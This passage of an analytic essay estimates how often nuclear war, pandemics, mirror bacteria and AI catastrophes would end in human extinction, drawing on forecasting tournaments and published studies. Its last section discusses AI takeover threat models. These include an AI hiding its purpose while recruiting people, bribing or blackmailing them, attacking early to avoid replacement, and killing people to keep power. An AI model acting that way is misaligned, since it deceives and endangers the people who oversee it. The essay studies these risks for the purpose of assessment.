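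Newer studies cover smaller wars and effects that the famine models leave out. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (Piacente, 2026) describes a simulation of a 5 Tg war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. The northern hemisphere cools by about 1 °C in the first year, and Russia by up to 5 °C. The disruption lasts about six years. About 40% of the long-lived radioactive material lands in the southern hemisphere. The highest accumulated dose in distant countries is 0.9 millisieverts, below natural background radiation, according to Rambler's *Ученые оценили климатические последствия ядерной войны на границе РФ и Украины*. The 150 Tg war has nearly 300 times the explosive yield of this one. If the dose rose in proportion, it would reach about 0.26 sieverts over several years, which would cause extra cancers but not wipe out a remote population.

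Nuclear war would also damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia et al., 2026) estimates that a 5 Tg war would cause up to 75,000 additional skin cancer deaths over the following century. After a 150 Tg war, skin cancer deaths would fall slightly, because the smoke would at first block the radiation. Damage to crops may be the greater threat to survivors. In an earlier simulation of the 150 Tg war, the ultraviolet index in the tropics exceeds 35 as the smoke clears, six to ten years after the war. The World Health Organization classes anything above 11 as extreme. Researchers have not yet worked out how such radiation would affect farming.

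### Whether the last groups would die out

For humans to go extinct, almost every group of survivors would have to die out, including those in the least affected places. In the second year after the 150 Tg war, Australia's harvest of major crops and its catch of marine fish would be 24% higher than normal, because the model's spring wheat grows better in cooler weather. New Zealand would do worse. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, a study of whether the city of Palmerston North could feed itself, uses New Zealand yields of 92% and 39% of normal for the 5 Tg and 150 Tg wars. (Its text gives the two figures in the opposite order, apparently by mistake.) The two countries have more than 30 million people, so for the world population to fall below 5,000, over 99.98% of them would have to die, along with nearly everyone elsewhere.

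The crop models cannot show whether these countries would keep functioning. Many refugees might arrive, and farms that depend on imported fuel and machinery might produce far less than the climate allows. *No Place to Hide?* points out that almost all industry needs electricity, so a long blackout could disrupt food storage, transport and the supply of fertiliser. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down water, power and financial systems far from the explosions. These failures could turn a moderate famine into a catastrophe, but they are less likely to cause extinction because some groups, such as subsistence farmers, depend little on these systems.

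Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied whether a collapse of civilisation would lead directly to extinction, thought this very unlikely after a catastrophe that killed 90% of people, and fairly unlikely even after one that killed 99.99%, leaving about 800,000. One argument for this view is that survivors would be scattered among places with different climates, foods and dangers, so whatever killed one group would often spare another. If there were twenty refuges of at least 5,000 people, each with an independent 50% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them failed would be about one in a million. But if a common cause had a 1% chance of killing them all, the risk would be at least 1%, however many refuges there were.

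Foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms and protein from bacteria fed on methane, could reduce the famine further, although Xia's team doubts that people could scale them up by the second year. These foods would probably save far more lives in countries that cannot feed themselves than in the places where the last survivors would live. They could therefore raise the extinction ratio while making everyone safer, because a war whose death toll they kept below 10% would no longer count in the denominator.

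### Grilo's estimate of 6 in a trillion

Vasco Grilo has tried to calculate the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war. His model multiplies three probabilities:

1.31% × 4.22% × 0.0001% = 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

The first is the annual chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, which Grilo derived from a Metaculus forecast of 29% by 2050. The second is the chance that, after at least one detonation, the world cannot produce enough calories for everyone. To estimate it, he ran a million simulations, drawing the number of detonations and the share aimed at cities from distributions based on Metaculus forecasts. For the soot from each kiloton of explosive yield, he fitted a distribution to two estimates that differ by a factor of nearly 70. Calories ran short if soot exceeded 84 Tg, a threshold he interpolated from the famine study's results for 47 and 150 Tg.

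The third probability, one in a million, is the chance of extinction if calories run short. Grilo then used the death tolls of past wars to make a separate estimate, an annual risk of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴. The geometric mean of the two estimates is 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about 6 in a trillion. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2050 is equivalent to about 3.6 in a million a year, 600,000 times as high.

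Almost all of this gap comes from the extinction ratio. Grilo's first two probabilities imply a 1.5% chance of a global calorie shortage between 2023 and 2050, and the superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050. The two forecasts are close, though they cover slightly different events. Dividing Grilo's final risk by his chance of a calorie shortage gives a ratio of about 1 in 93 million, while the superforecasters' ratio for 2050 was 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

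Grilo's figure is low partly because he took the geometric mean of his two estimates. Someone who thinks each estimate is equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average, which is 47 times higher. That average is still about 13,000 times lower than the superforecasters' estimate. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the one-in-a-million figure.

### The one-in-a-million assumption

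Grilo based this number on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies a one-in-a-million chance of extinction in an average year. A critic objected that this is the risk in ordinary times, and that we need the risk during a severe famine. If one in a million applied to humans both with and without a nuclear war, the war would add nothing to the danger. Grilo replied that humans are normally much safer than other mammals, and that only a calorie shortage would put us in the position of a typical species. His reply makes the assumption consistent, but it doesn't show that the number is right, because the average year in a species' existence doesn't include a nuclear winter.

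Another critic argued that unmodelled mechanisms must account for most of any risk this small. Before the 2007 financial crisis, some models gave astronomically low probabilities to the losses that followed, and even multiplying those probabilities by a hundred would not have made them useful. Suppose we are 99% confident in Grilo's estimate of one in a million, and give a 1% chance to some overlooked mechanism that would cause extinction in a tenth of these famines. The ratio is then 0.1%, a thousand times his figure, and nearly all of it comes from that mechanism.

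Grilo answered that his one-in-a-million estimate was already meant to cover unknown mechanisms, and that he would have chosen a far lower number without them. He also thought it would be very surprising if his model missed 99.9998% of the risk, as it must if the superforecasters are right. He thought we should not give a pessimistic model much weight merely because someone can propose it. He compared human extinction through war to a person growing ten metres tall, which we can rule out even though the human body is complicated.

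Grilo is right that a pessimistic model needs some support before we give it even 1%. But we know why people cannot grow to ten metres, and we have measured enormous numbers of them, whereas nobody has observed a large nuclear war. It is also unsurprising for a model to miss 99.9998% of a risk when the part it covers is nearly zero. Grilo is also right that unknown factors could make the risk lower as well as higher, but a risk of one in a million can fall by only one in a million, while it can rise by much more. The average over plausible models will therefore be well above his estimate unless we are extremely confident in it.

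### What a 7% ratio would require

If the overlooked mechanism in the example caused extinction in a tenth of nuclear catastrophes, we would need to give it a 19% chance of being real to reach the superforecasters' ratio of 1.9%, and a 69% chance to reach the nuclear specialists' 6.9%. Doubt about the models could justify 19%, though it seems high. To justify 69%, we would have to be fairly confident that the models are missing something lethal. A ratio between about 0.01% and 1% fits the research best, and we cannot narrow it much further with the evidence available.

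Some specialists may hold that belief. Brian Toon, a member of Xia's team, writes that deaths from environmental change and social breakdown could approach "the population of the planet" in the abstract of CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a lecture scheduled for 13 October at Stanford University. He compares nuclear winter to the aftermath of the asteroid that wiped out about 75% of known species 66 million years ago, although he calls the asteroid's effects more extreme. By Grilo's figures, that impact put about 15,000 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, 100 times as much as the largest war in the famine study. Someone who sees nuclear winter as a smaller version of that event might well give a 7% chance that it would kill nearly everyone. But even if nearly everyone died, tens of millions of people could still be alive.

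Other specialists may have imagined a different kind of war, with much larger arsenals late in the century or with powers that deliberately tried to kill everyone. One tournament team thought extinction would require the nuclear powers to try this and succeed. A critic of Grilo's estimate argued that an all-out war could release a state's hidden biological weapons while disrupting the defences against them, and Grilo asked what evidence there was for this. A pandemic could reach islands that the bombs and the cold had spared, so such a war could be far deadlier than anything in the climate models. However, forecasters might attribute the resulting extinction to the pathogen.

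## Why natural and engineered pandemics differ

To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to infect almost everyone and kill almost everyone it infected. The superforecasters thought engineered pathogens were more likely to do this than natural ones. Their medians imply that an engineered catastrophe is about seven times as likely as a natural one to end in extinction, while the biorisk experts' medians imply 28 times.

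### What stops a natural pathogen

The survivors of a pandemic are the people who never caught the disease and those who recovered from it. For fewer than 5,000 of 8 billion people to survive, these two groups together would have to make up less than one person in 1.6 million. A disease that infected 95% of humanity and killed 95% of those it infected would leave 780 million people alive, about half of whom had never had it.

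Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, note that untreated rabies is nearly always fatal and that chickenpox can infect over 95% of a population, but no known disease is both that lethal and that widespread. Natural selection is part of the reason, because a pathogen that kills its hosts often spreads less well. Some people also have rare genetic resistance. If one person in 100,000 were immune to a disease that killed everyone else, 80,000 people would survive, which is sixteen times the tournament's threshold for extinction.

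Distance and behaviour also protect people. Remote groups may never meet a carrier, and people avoid one another when they see a deadly disease coming. *Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad 2023) cites an estimate that simple measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have reduced COVID-19 cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. A deadlier disease would presumably frighten people into stricter isolation.

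The Western Abenaki, a Native American people, lost 98% of their population to European diseases, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie. They note that such collapses were worst when several diseases arrived at once among people with no immunity. A 98% loss worldwide would leave 160 million people. According to Williams's summary, one tournament team thought global travel had made a repeat less likely, because deaths on that scale would now require a pathogen new to humans. Travel would also spread a new pathogen faster.

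Disease has rarely wiped out a species. The only confirmed case among mammals is a rat that lived on Christmas Island, which is small and remote and left survivors nowhere to hide. Ord argues that humanity and similar species have lasted too long for the extinction risk from all natural causes to exceed 0.1% per century. The superforecasters' median estimate for natural pathogens amounts to about 0.002% per century, some forty times lower. The fossil record is consistent with a risk that low but does not establish it.

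### Which limits design could weaken

Deliberate design could most plausibly weaken the limits set by evolution. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill, while a human designer might want one that does both. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that laboratory experiments have separately made some viruses more transmissible, more lethal and more resistant to treatment, and they think biotechnology might one day combine such traits. The tournament's forecasters disagreed about how hard this would be.

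Medicine might also help less against a pathogen designed to defeat it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that bringing the world's health systems up to international standards would reduce deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20%, but the risk of extinction by only 1%. If the risk of catastrophe also fell by 20%, better health care would raise the extinction-to-catastrophe ratio by about a quarter, much as famine foods could raise the nuclear ratio.

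A pathogen's designer has less control over where people live and how they respond. Making a pathogen more lethal doesn't make remote communities easier to reach, and it gives everyone else more reason to avoid contact. These limits are probably the main reason to expect some people to survive even a deliberate attack.

The ratio also depends on attackers' aims. Many of the tournament's forecasters doubted that states would want biological weapons, because these weapons are hard to aim and others work better. That is a reason to expect fewer attacks, but it may raise the ratio. If governments that want to win wars avoid biological weapons, a larger share of the remaining attackers may want to kill indiscriminately.

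### Extending the curve of past deaths

Another way to estimate the ratio is to ask how quickly disasters become rarer as they become larger. Suppose the chance that an event kills more than N people is

P(deaths > N) = C × N^−a,

where C and a are constants. This is a power law, and a larger exponent a means that big events are rarer compared with small ones. Multiplying the number of deaths by ten always multiplies the probability by 10^−a. Since extinction kills about ten times as many people as the smallest catastrophe, the extinction ratio would be about 10^−a. The exponents below come from working backwards from the tournament's ratios.

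| Danger | Superforecasters' ratio | Implied a | Specialists' ratio | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 17.8% | 0.75 | 25% | 0.60 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.9% | 1.7 | 6.9% | 1.2 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.3% | 1.9 | 33% | 0.48 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.2% | 2.7 | 1.2% | 1.9 |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie take their exponents from earlier research on actual violence. The exponent is about 0.5 for terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons, and 0.41 for 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. If these curves continued to extinction, 32% of the attacks and 39% of the wars that killed a tenth of humanity would kill nearly everyone. The biorisk experts' ratio of 33% is close to the 32% for terrorism, although nothing suggests that the experts calculated it this way.

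Millett and Snyder-Beattie did not follow the curves to the end. They stopped at 5 billion deaths and assumed that a tenth of the events beyond that point would lead to extinction, for example because society broke down. With one attack a year, their annual risk of extinction from bioterrorism is

1 × (5 billion)^−0.5 × 10% = 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

The estimate for biological warfare is based on one new war every two years, with biological weapons responsible for a tenth of the very largest. This gives an extinction risk of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, the extinction risks from biological attacks and warfare add up to about 0.015%, close to the superforecasters' 0.01% for engineered pathogens. The same curves give a chance of about 0.36% that such an attack or war kills at least 800 million people, so the implied ratio of extinction to catastrophe is about 4%.

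That 4% depends on the assumed one in ten, which has no data behind it. Assuming one in a hundred would give 0.4%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their estimates rough guesses and warn that historical data cannot reflect technology that would let many more people build advanced weapons. Their separate calculation for accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens assumes that one resulting pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they describe as somewhat arbitrary. It also isn't an extinction-to-catastrophe ratio, because most of those pandemics would kill far less than a tenth of humanity.

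The more basic objection is that a power law for deaths takes no account of how many people are left, or of how much harder they are to kill than the earlier victims. Going from 90% dead to all but 5,000 dead adds only 11% to the death toll, so with an exponent of 0.5 the curve gives an attack that kills 90% of humanity a 95% chance of killing nearly everyone. But the last tenth would include the people who were hardest to infect, such as islanders, the immune and those who had already isolated themselves. We cannot learn how hard it would be to reach them from attacks that killed a few people, or even from the world wars.

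The extinction ratio therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, even when the curves agree about the smaller catastrophes on which we might have some evidence. Vasco Grilo's *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future* applies the power law to the ratio of the initial population to the final one, so that each tenfold drop in survivors is equally likely given the last. The superforecasters' medians for engineered pathogens imply that 20% of those that kill 1% of humanity go on to kill 10%. If we fit both kinds of curve to those medians, extending the curve for deaths gives an extinction ratio of 20%, while extending Grilo's gives about one in 10^104.

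The superforecasters' actual ratio of 1.3% lies between these extremes. Measured in deaths, their exponent is 0.7 for the step from 1% to 10% dead and 1.9 for the step to extinction. This is the kind of increase we would expect if the objection were right. The biorisk experts' exponent stays close to 0.5 for both steps, as if the last survivors were no harder to kill than anyone else, but this could be chance because there are only seven answers.

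### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists described an organism, the mirror bacterium, that might evade several of these limits at once. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. None exists, and Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* (2026) reports that most experts think the first is one to three decades away.

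Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warn in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that many immune defences might fail against mirror bacteria, because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also fail to attack them. The bacteria could then persist in the environment, infect animals and plants as well as people, and repeatedly expose people to infection. The group could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Some members had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had initially doubted that the risk was serious, but the group now recommends that nobody create them.

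If the warning is right, the usual reasons to expect survivors are weaker. Avoiding other people would give little protection against bacteria in soil or water. A bacterium that could live without a host would lose little by killing one, so the trade-off between lethality and spread might not limit how deadly it is. Inherited resistance might protect fewer people if the same defences failed in nearly everyone. Crop damage could also kill people who escaped infection.

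Even so, catastrophe would be easier to reach than extinction. Adamala and colleagues expect that countermeasures could not stop the bacteria from spreading worldwide, but might offer limited or local protection. Protecting 10,000 people would barely reduce the death toll, but it could keep the population above the tournament's extinction threshold. If the bacteria took decades to spread through the world's ecosystems, the tournament's five-year window and 2100 cut-off might also exclude much of the harm.

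Biologists disagree about how well mirror bacteria would do outside a laboratory. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the biochemist Andrew Ellington expects them to compete badly with ordinary microbes. Many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues accept this disadvantage but argue that many environments contain enough usable nutrients, and that freedom from predators could make up for the rest. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, from the news site kz24.news (2026), British scientific advisers suggested that the reversed molecules that help a bacterium escape the immune system might also make it worse at infecting cells.

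In the response *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, a non-biologist who had doubted that a global catastrophe was possible credits the scientists' technical report with filling in the details of how one could happen. Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the warning, says in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that there is not yet enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

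Later work has dealt more with prevention than with that uncertainty. According to kz24.news, a scientific advisory board to the UN Secretary-General warned in 2026 that mirror cells could spread among people or in the environment. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone anywhere from creating them, and scientists and regulators discussed the issue in Singapore on 28 September. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026) calls for global rules and for checks on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, while leaving researchers free to make individual mirror molecules for medicines. The disagreement may last because nobody can observe how a living mirror bacterium behaves without creating the danger.

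Mirror bacteria are a reason to doubt that the limits on known diseases apply to every possible pathogen, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular extinction-to-catastrophe ratio. That ratio also depends on what share of engineered catastrophes would involve such organisms, and a successful ban would make that share very small.

### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

Thorstad thinks that many leading effective altruists overestimate biological risk. He mainly criticises Ord, who gives a 1 in 30 (3.3%) chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over a century and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. Thorstad argues that Ord lists familiar facts about laboratory accidents and weapons programmes without showing how they lead to numbers that high. He notes that even the most favourable published power-law estimate is orders of magnitude lower. Adding Millett and Snyder-Beattie's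 two risks over a century gives about 0.02%, roughly 170 times lower than Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, although Ord also counts permanent collapses that leave survivors.

Thorstad says nobody believes that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. A commenter named Steven replied that we should instead imagine 10,000 different natural pandemics and ask how many would kill more than half, or more than 90%, of those infected, because COVID-19 killed far fewer than 5%. He is right about the test, but another commenter pointed out that Ord doesn't answer that question either. Ord also says that most of the remaining natural risk comes from a permanent collapse of civilisation. His 1 in 10,000 estimate is therefore little evidence about the risk of extinction as the tournament defines it.

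Thorstad thinks Ord plays up the Soviet bioweapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists. He quotes an expert who concluded that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord, like Millett and Snyder-Beattie, also says that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought human extinction. Thorstad disputes this, one of the standard examples, and says the research record clearly shows that the cult did not.

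Steven objected that a weapons programme with 2085 technology would be very different from one with 1985 technology, and that we can't yet have empirical evidence about 2085. The other commenter answered that trends still provide some evidence. Researchers could check, for instance, whether laboratory accidents become more common as the cost of reading DNA falls. Vaccines and protective equipment will also improve.

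Thorstad shows that Ord's published reasons do not justify 1 in 30, but the true risk may not be negligible. His claim that most experts are deeply sceptical needs more support than the few researchers he quotes in this essay. Much of his case concerns whether anyone will be able and willing to build such a weapon. If he is right, an engineered catastrophe is less likely, but its extinction ratio could still be high. His stronger evidence for a low ratio is that societies recovered from past plagues that killed a quarter to a half of the people in whole regions.

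### Why the experts and superforecasters differ

The medians for natural and engineered pathogens add up to a 1.01% chance of extinction by 2100 for the seven biorisk experts and 0.012% for the 73 superforecasters (77 in one table of Williams's post). The experts' figure is more than 80 times the superforecasters', yet the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory leaks and attacks with biological weapons.

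Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall forecasts with their forecasts for particular causes, or that the experts may have had in mind a cause the questions missed, such as a pathogen released by an AI. Another possibility is that the groups agreed about small attacks but disagreed about how large an attack could become. The questions on weapons asked about attacks that kill 1,000 or 100,000 people, and a catastrophe that kills 800 million would be 8,000 times as deadly as the larger of these. With a power-law exponent of 0.5, about one in 90 attacks that kill 100,000 people would grow that large, but with an exponent of 0.7, only about one in 540 would. Two people who agree about the smaller attacks could therefore differ sixfold on the probability of catastrophe, and by much more on extinction if only one of them expects the last survivors to be hard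 to reach.

The experts may also have known of dangers that the superforecasters hadn't considered. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity research that included mirror life in 2019, three years before the tournament and five before the public warning. We don't know whether any of the seven had heard of it. Alternatively, FRI's recruitment may have favoured people who were already unusually worried.

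Written reasons would help us choose between these explanations. For AI and nuclear war, we can read why the teams expected survivors and judge their arguments. For pathogens, the written arguments cover only smaller disasters, so we can't tell which limits the superforecasters trusted or which ones the experts expected to fail. This makes the pathogen ratios the weakest in the comparison. Even the superforecasters, who were numerous enough that chance should have little effect on their median, could have shared a mistake. The lack of discussion about pathogens probably matters less, since months of discussion changed few minds about the other dangers.

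Secrecy also makes the wider debate harder to settle. Thorstad complains that he has struggled to get effective altruists to tell him directly what they think the threat is. Some of them may have good reasons for keeping quiet, but people shouldn't be persuaded by an argument they can't examine. A future survey could ask forecasters which protections they expect to fail, such as immunity, distance or medicine, without asking how anyone would defeat them.

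## Why an AI catastrophe might leave no survivors

The last survivors of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would mostly be people whom the cold or the disease had happened to miss. The famine after a nuclear war would ease when sunlight returned, and an epidemic would fade when too few people were left to infect. But an AI system with its own goals could search for survivors, change its methods when one failed, and continue for decades if it kept the power stations, factories and machines it needed.

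An AI would also be less vulnerable to its own weapons. People who released a pathogen to kill everyone would have to die too, because protecting themselves would leave survivors. An AI cannot catch a disease and does not need crops, although a collapse of industry could cut off its electricity and spare parts.

Having many refuges would protect humanity much less from an AI that was searching for them than from a nuclear war, because the refuges' fates would no longer be independent. If there were a 30% chance that the AI was willing and able to destroy every refuge, the chance of extinction would be at least 30%, whether there were twenty refuges or two hundred.

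All this applies only to AI systems that pursue aims of their own over long periods. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a weapon, some people would probably survive for the same reasons as in any other terrorist attack.

### Why middling outcomes might be rare

Another reason to expect a high ratio is that an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity may also be able to kill everyone else. It would have overcome much of the resistance from governments and armies, and the survivors would have fewer soldiers, factories and working communications. A much weaker AI would probably have failed long before it killed 800 million people. Few AI attacks would therefore end with a death toll between a tenth of humanity and nearly everyone.

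One critic made a similar point in an online discussion of AI takeover. The critic could describe several ways everyone might die, and others in which an AI failed after killing millions, but knew of no account of how roughly a billion people would die and the rest survive.

The size of this effect depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose, for illustration, that killing everyone takes four times as much capability as killing a tenth of people. If capability doubles every six months, AI would become able to kill everyone only a year after it became able to kill a tenth. If capability doubles every ten years, the gap would be twenty years. An AI that planned ahead could also wait until it was strong enough to win, because people would probably try to shut it down after a failed attack. But an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might attack early.

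An AI able to kill the remaining people would also have to be willing to. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes a forecaster under the alias Riley, who expects that an AI misaligned enough to kill 60% of the population on its own initiative would very likely not mind killing the rest. Such an AI would have shown that it valued human life less than whatever it gained by killing. But it might still value human life a little, which could be enough for it to spare the survivors if it had to give up almost nothing to do so.

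### Takeovers and other AI catastrophes

The tournament's question about AI covered misuse, accidents and wars in which AI helped one side, as well as AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of the world from humans. We can separate takeovers from the rest with a weighted average:

r = w × r(takeover) + (1 − w) × r(other).

Here r is the extinction ratio for AI, and w is the share of AI catastrophes that are takeovers. The other two terms are the shares of takeover catastrophes and of other AI catastrophes that end in extinction. If a third of AI catastrophes are takeovers, half of those kill everyone, and 2% of the others do, then

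r = 1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 2% = 18%.

These inputs are invented to reproduce the superforecasters' figure. The 2% is close to the superforecasters' ratios for nuclear weapons (1.9%) and engineered pathogens (1.3%), which assumes that a war or pathogen would leave survivors about as often with AI's help as without it. Raising the 2% to 6% would increase r only to about 21%, because takeovers cause over 90% of the extinctions in the example.

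Very different beliefs about takeovers can produce the same overall ratio. The table holds the 2% fixed and shows what share of AI catastrophes would have to be takeovers for the overall ratio to be 17.8%.

| Share of takeover catastrophes that end in extinction | Share of AI catastrophes that are takeovers |
|---|---|
| 25% | 69% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 17% |

A superforecaster who gives a ratio of 17.8% may therefore think that an AI in control of the world would nearly always kill everyone, or that it usually would not. We cannot tell which from the published medians.

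The formula can also explain the ratio's rise over time as a rise in the share of AI catastrophes that are takeovers. If half of takeover catastrophes end in extinction, the superforecasters' ratio of 4.1% for catastrophes by 2050 implies that about 4% of AI catastrophes are takeovers, while their ratio for 2100 implies 33%. The AI specialists' ratio of 25% for 2100 implies 48%. The two groups could therefore give different ratios even if they agreed on how often takeover catastrophes end in extinction.

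If an AI tries to take over, kills a fifth of humanity and is then defeated, the catastrophe belongs under "other", so a few such failures would greatly lower r. The selection argument is in effect a claim that such failures would be rare. A takeover that kills hardly anyone does not meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, so the formula does not include it.

### Whether an AI could reach the last survivors

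The tournament's teams gave several reasons to think an AI would fail to kill everyone. One team said the task would be incredibly difficult and that an AI would have to focus on it explicitly, because tracking down all but 5,000 people would take enormous resources. Another argued that while an AI was still trying to secure mines, computer chips and robot factories, the armed forces of several countries, including some forces under the sea, would be trying to destroy them.

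Sceptics in the later project that Rosenberg and colleagues describe named places where people might survive. Iqaluit, the capital of the Canadian territory of Nunavut, has nearly 10,000 people, and outsiders can reach it only by air or sea. In Papua New Guinea, more than seven million people live by subsistence farming in rural areas. Papua New Guinea is the stronger example, since Iqaluit depends on ships and aircraft for supplies and might not last long without them. Either population would exceed the tournament's threshold if it survived.

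People who were worried about AI replied that it could change the world before it attacked. One of them, using the alias Pascal, expected AI to bring several years of explosive economic growth first. By then few people would live anywhere inaccessible, and the AI would know where those people were. Another argued that we should take little comfort from being unable to think of a way to kill everyone, because an AI much more intelligent than us would think of ways that we cannot. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that extinction is impossible, but it gives us no way to tell whether the chance is 10% or 90%.

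RAND, which has long studied nuclear war, looked for ways AI could kill everyone using technology we already understand. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

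Consistent with the climate research discussed earlier, the team concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched every nuclear warhead in the world. They considered a pandemic a more plausible cause of extinction, because they thought a combination of pathogens could probably be made lethal to nearly everyone. The main obstacle was again that communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them some other way.

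Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people could move to cooler places, even the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The AI would have to have them produced without anyone detecting and stopping it.

Vermeer's team identified four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going without humans to support it. The team thought an attempt would fail if any of these was missing, but that someone might plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. RAND's report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless found AI unlikely to wipe out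 humanity on its own at present, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

RAND's findings weaken the selection argument if the AI has only today's weapons. With nuclear weapons or an ordinary pandemic, it could kill far more than a tenth of humanity and still be far from killing everyone. Using several methods one after another would be more dangerous than using any one alone, but the AI would have to survive the collapse that the first one caused.

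That last requirement is probably the hardest to meet with current technology. In Rosenberg and colleagues' report, a participant argues that an AI would not need robots, because it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. This might work at the start of an attack, but it would work less well towards the end, when few people were left and the AI still needed workers to keep its power stations running. An AI with enough robots would not have this problem, so the ratio should rise as industry depends less on human workers.

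### Whether it would want to

An AI able to kill everyone might have no reason to do so. One tournament team compared remote peoples to raccoons and argued that an AI would not bother to exterminate them because they would pose little or no threat. Another thought that even an AI trying to turn everything into paperclips, a standard example of a harmful goal, would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for material. A third asked why an AI would confine itself to the Earth's resources when there are far more in space.

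Sceptics in the later project added that violence is risky and uses up resources, and that an AI might get more by controlling people or cooperating with them. One compared killing everyone to eradicating cockroaches from every inch of the Earth, which nobody has ever seriously tried.

These arguments are stronger if the AI has to hunt people down than if people die as a side effect of something else. One tournament team imagined an AI that lowered atmospheric oxygen to stop metal from rusting, and another imagined one that cooled the planet to help its computers run efficiently. People in remote places would be no safer than anyone else from changes like these, and the AI would not have to look for them. Humans have similarly driven many species extinct without wanting to.

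In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that a powerful AI might kill people deliberately because those who built it could build another, and it would not want a rival. He also thinks it would make little sense for an AI to leave clever opponents behind. This is a good reason to destroy laboratories, chip factories and armies, but a weaker reason to kill subsistence farmers, who could not build a rival AI for a very long time.

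Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known advocates of the view that a takeover would kill nearly everyone, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On their view, an AI doesn't have to hate people to use their land, their energy and even the atoms in their bodies for something else. If it could expand its industry without limit, it would eventually reach the farmers too, even if it had ignored them during the takeover.

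In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that AIs with effectively all the power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks most AIs with that much power would have at least a small motive to spare people, and that this would usually be enough for them to do so.

He thinks this because an AI would give up very little by sparing people. He estimates that keeping everyone alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. If the AI went on to use the resources of space, it would probably lose well under a billionth of what it could eventually have. Even an AI that cared a billion times more about other things might accept that loss. It could still ruin the Earth's environment and keep people in a shelter, which would be a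 smaller sacrifice than preserving the planet.

The AI's small motive to keep humans alive could come from its training or from trade. Greenblatt suggests that the AI might later meet aliens who cared about humans and would reward it for having spared them. He also mentions acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by predicting what each would do for the other.

He puts the chance of at least a small motive at about 85%, and the chance that it would not be enough at about 20%. It might not be enough if the AI was impatient, if several AIs were racing to expand and could not agree to slow down, or if the AI never got round to such a minor priority. The two figures give about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and saves people from industrial growth (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68). After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that do not want to expand quickly, he estimates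 that industrial growth would kill a large share of humanity in about 25% of takeovers and everyone in 15%.

Greenblatt also gives a 4% chance that people go extinct because an AI actively wants to kill them or change them beyond recognition. If industrial growth does not cause extinction, he gives a 5% chance that the takeover itself does, because killing people helps the AI win or keep power. He thinks weaker AIs would kill more people during a takeover, since they would find it harder to win otherwise. A small motive to keep people alive would not prevent these deaths, because sparing people could make the AI lose.

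Overall, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. They are still useful because he explains the beliefs behind them.

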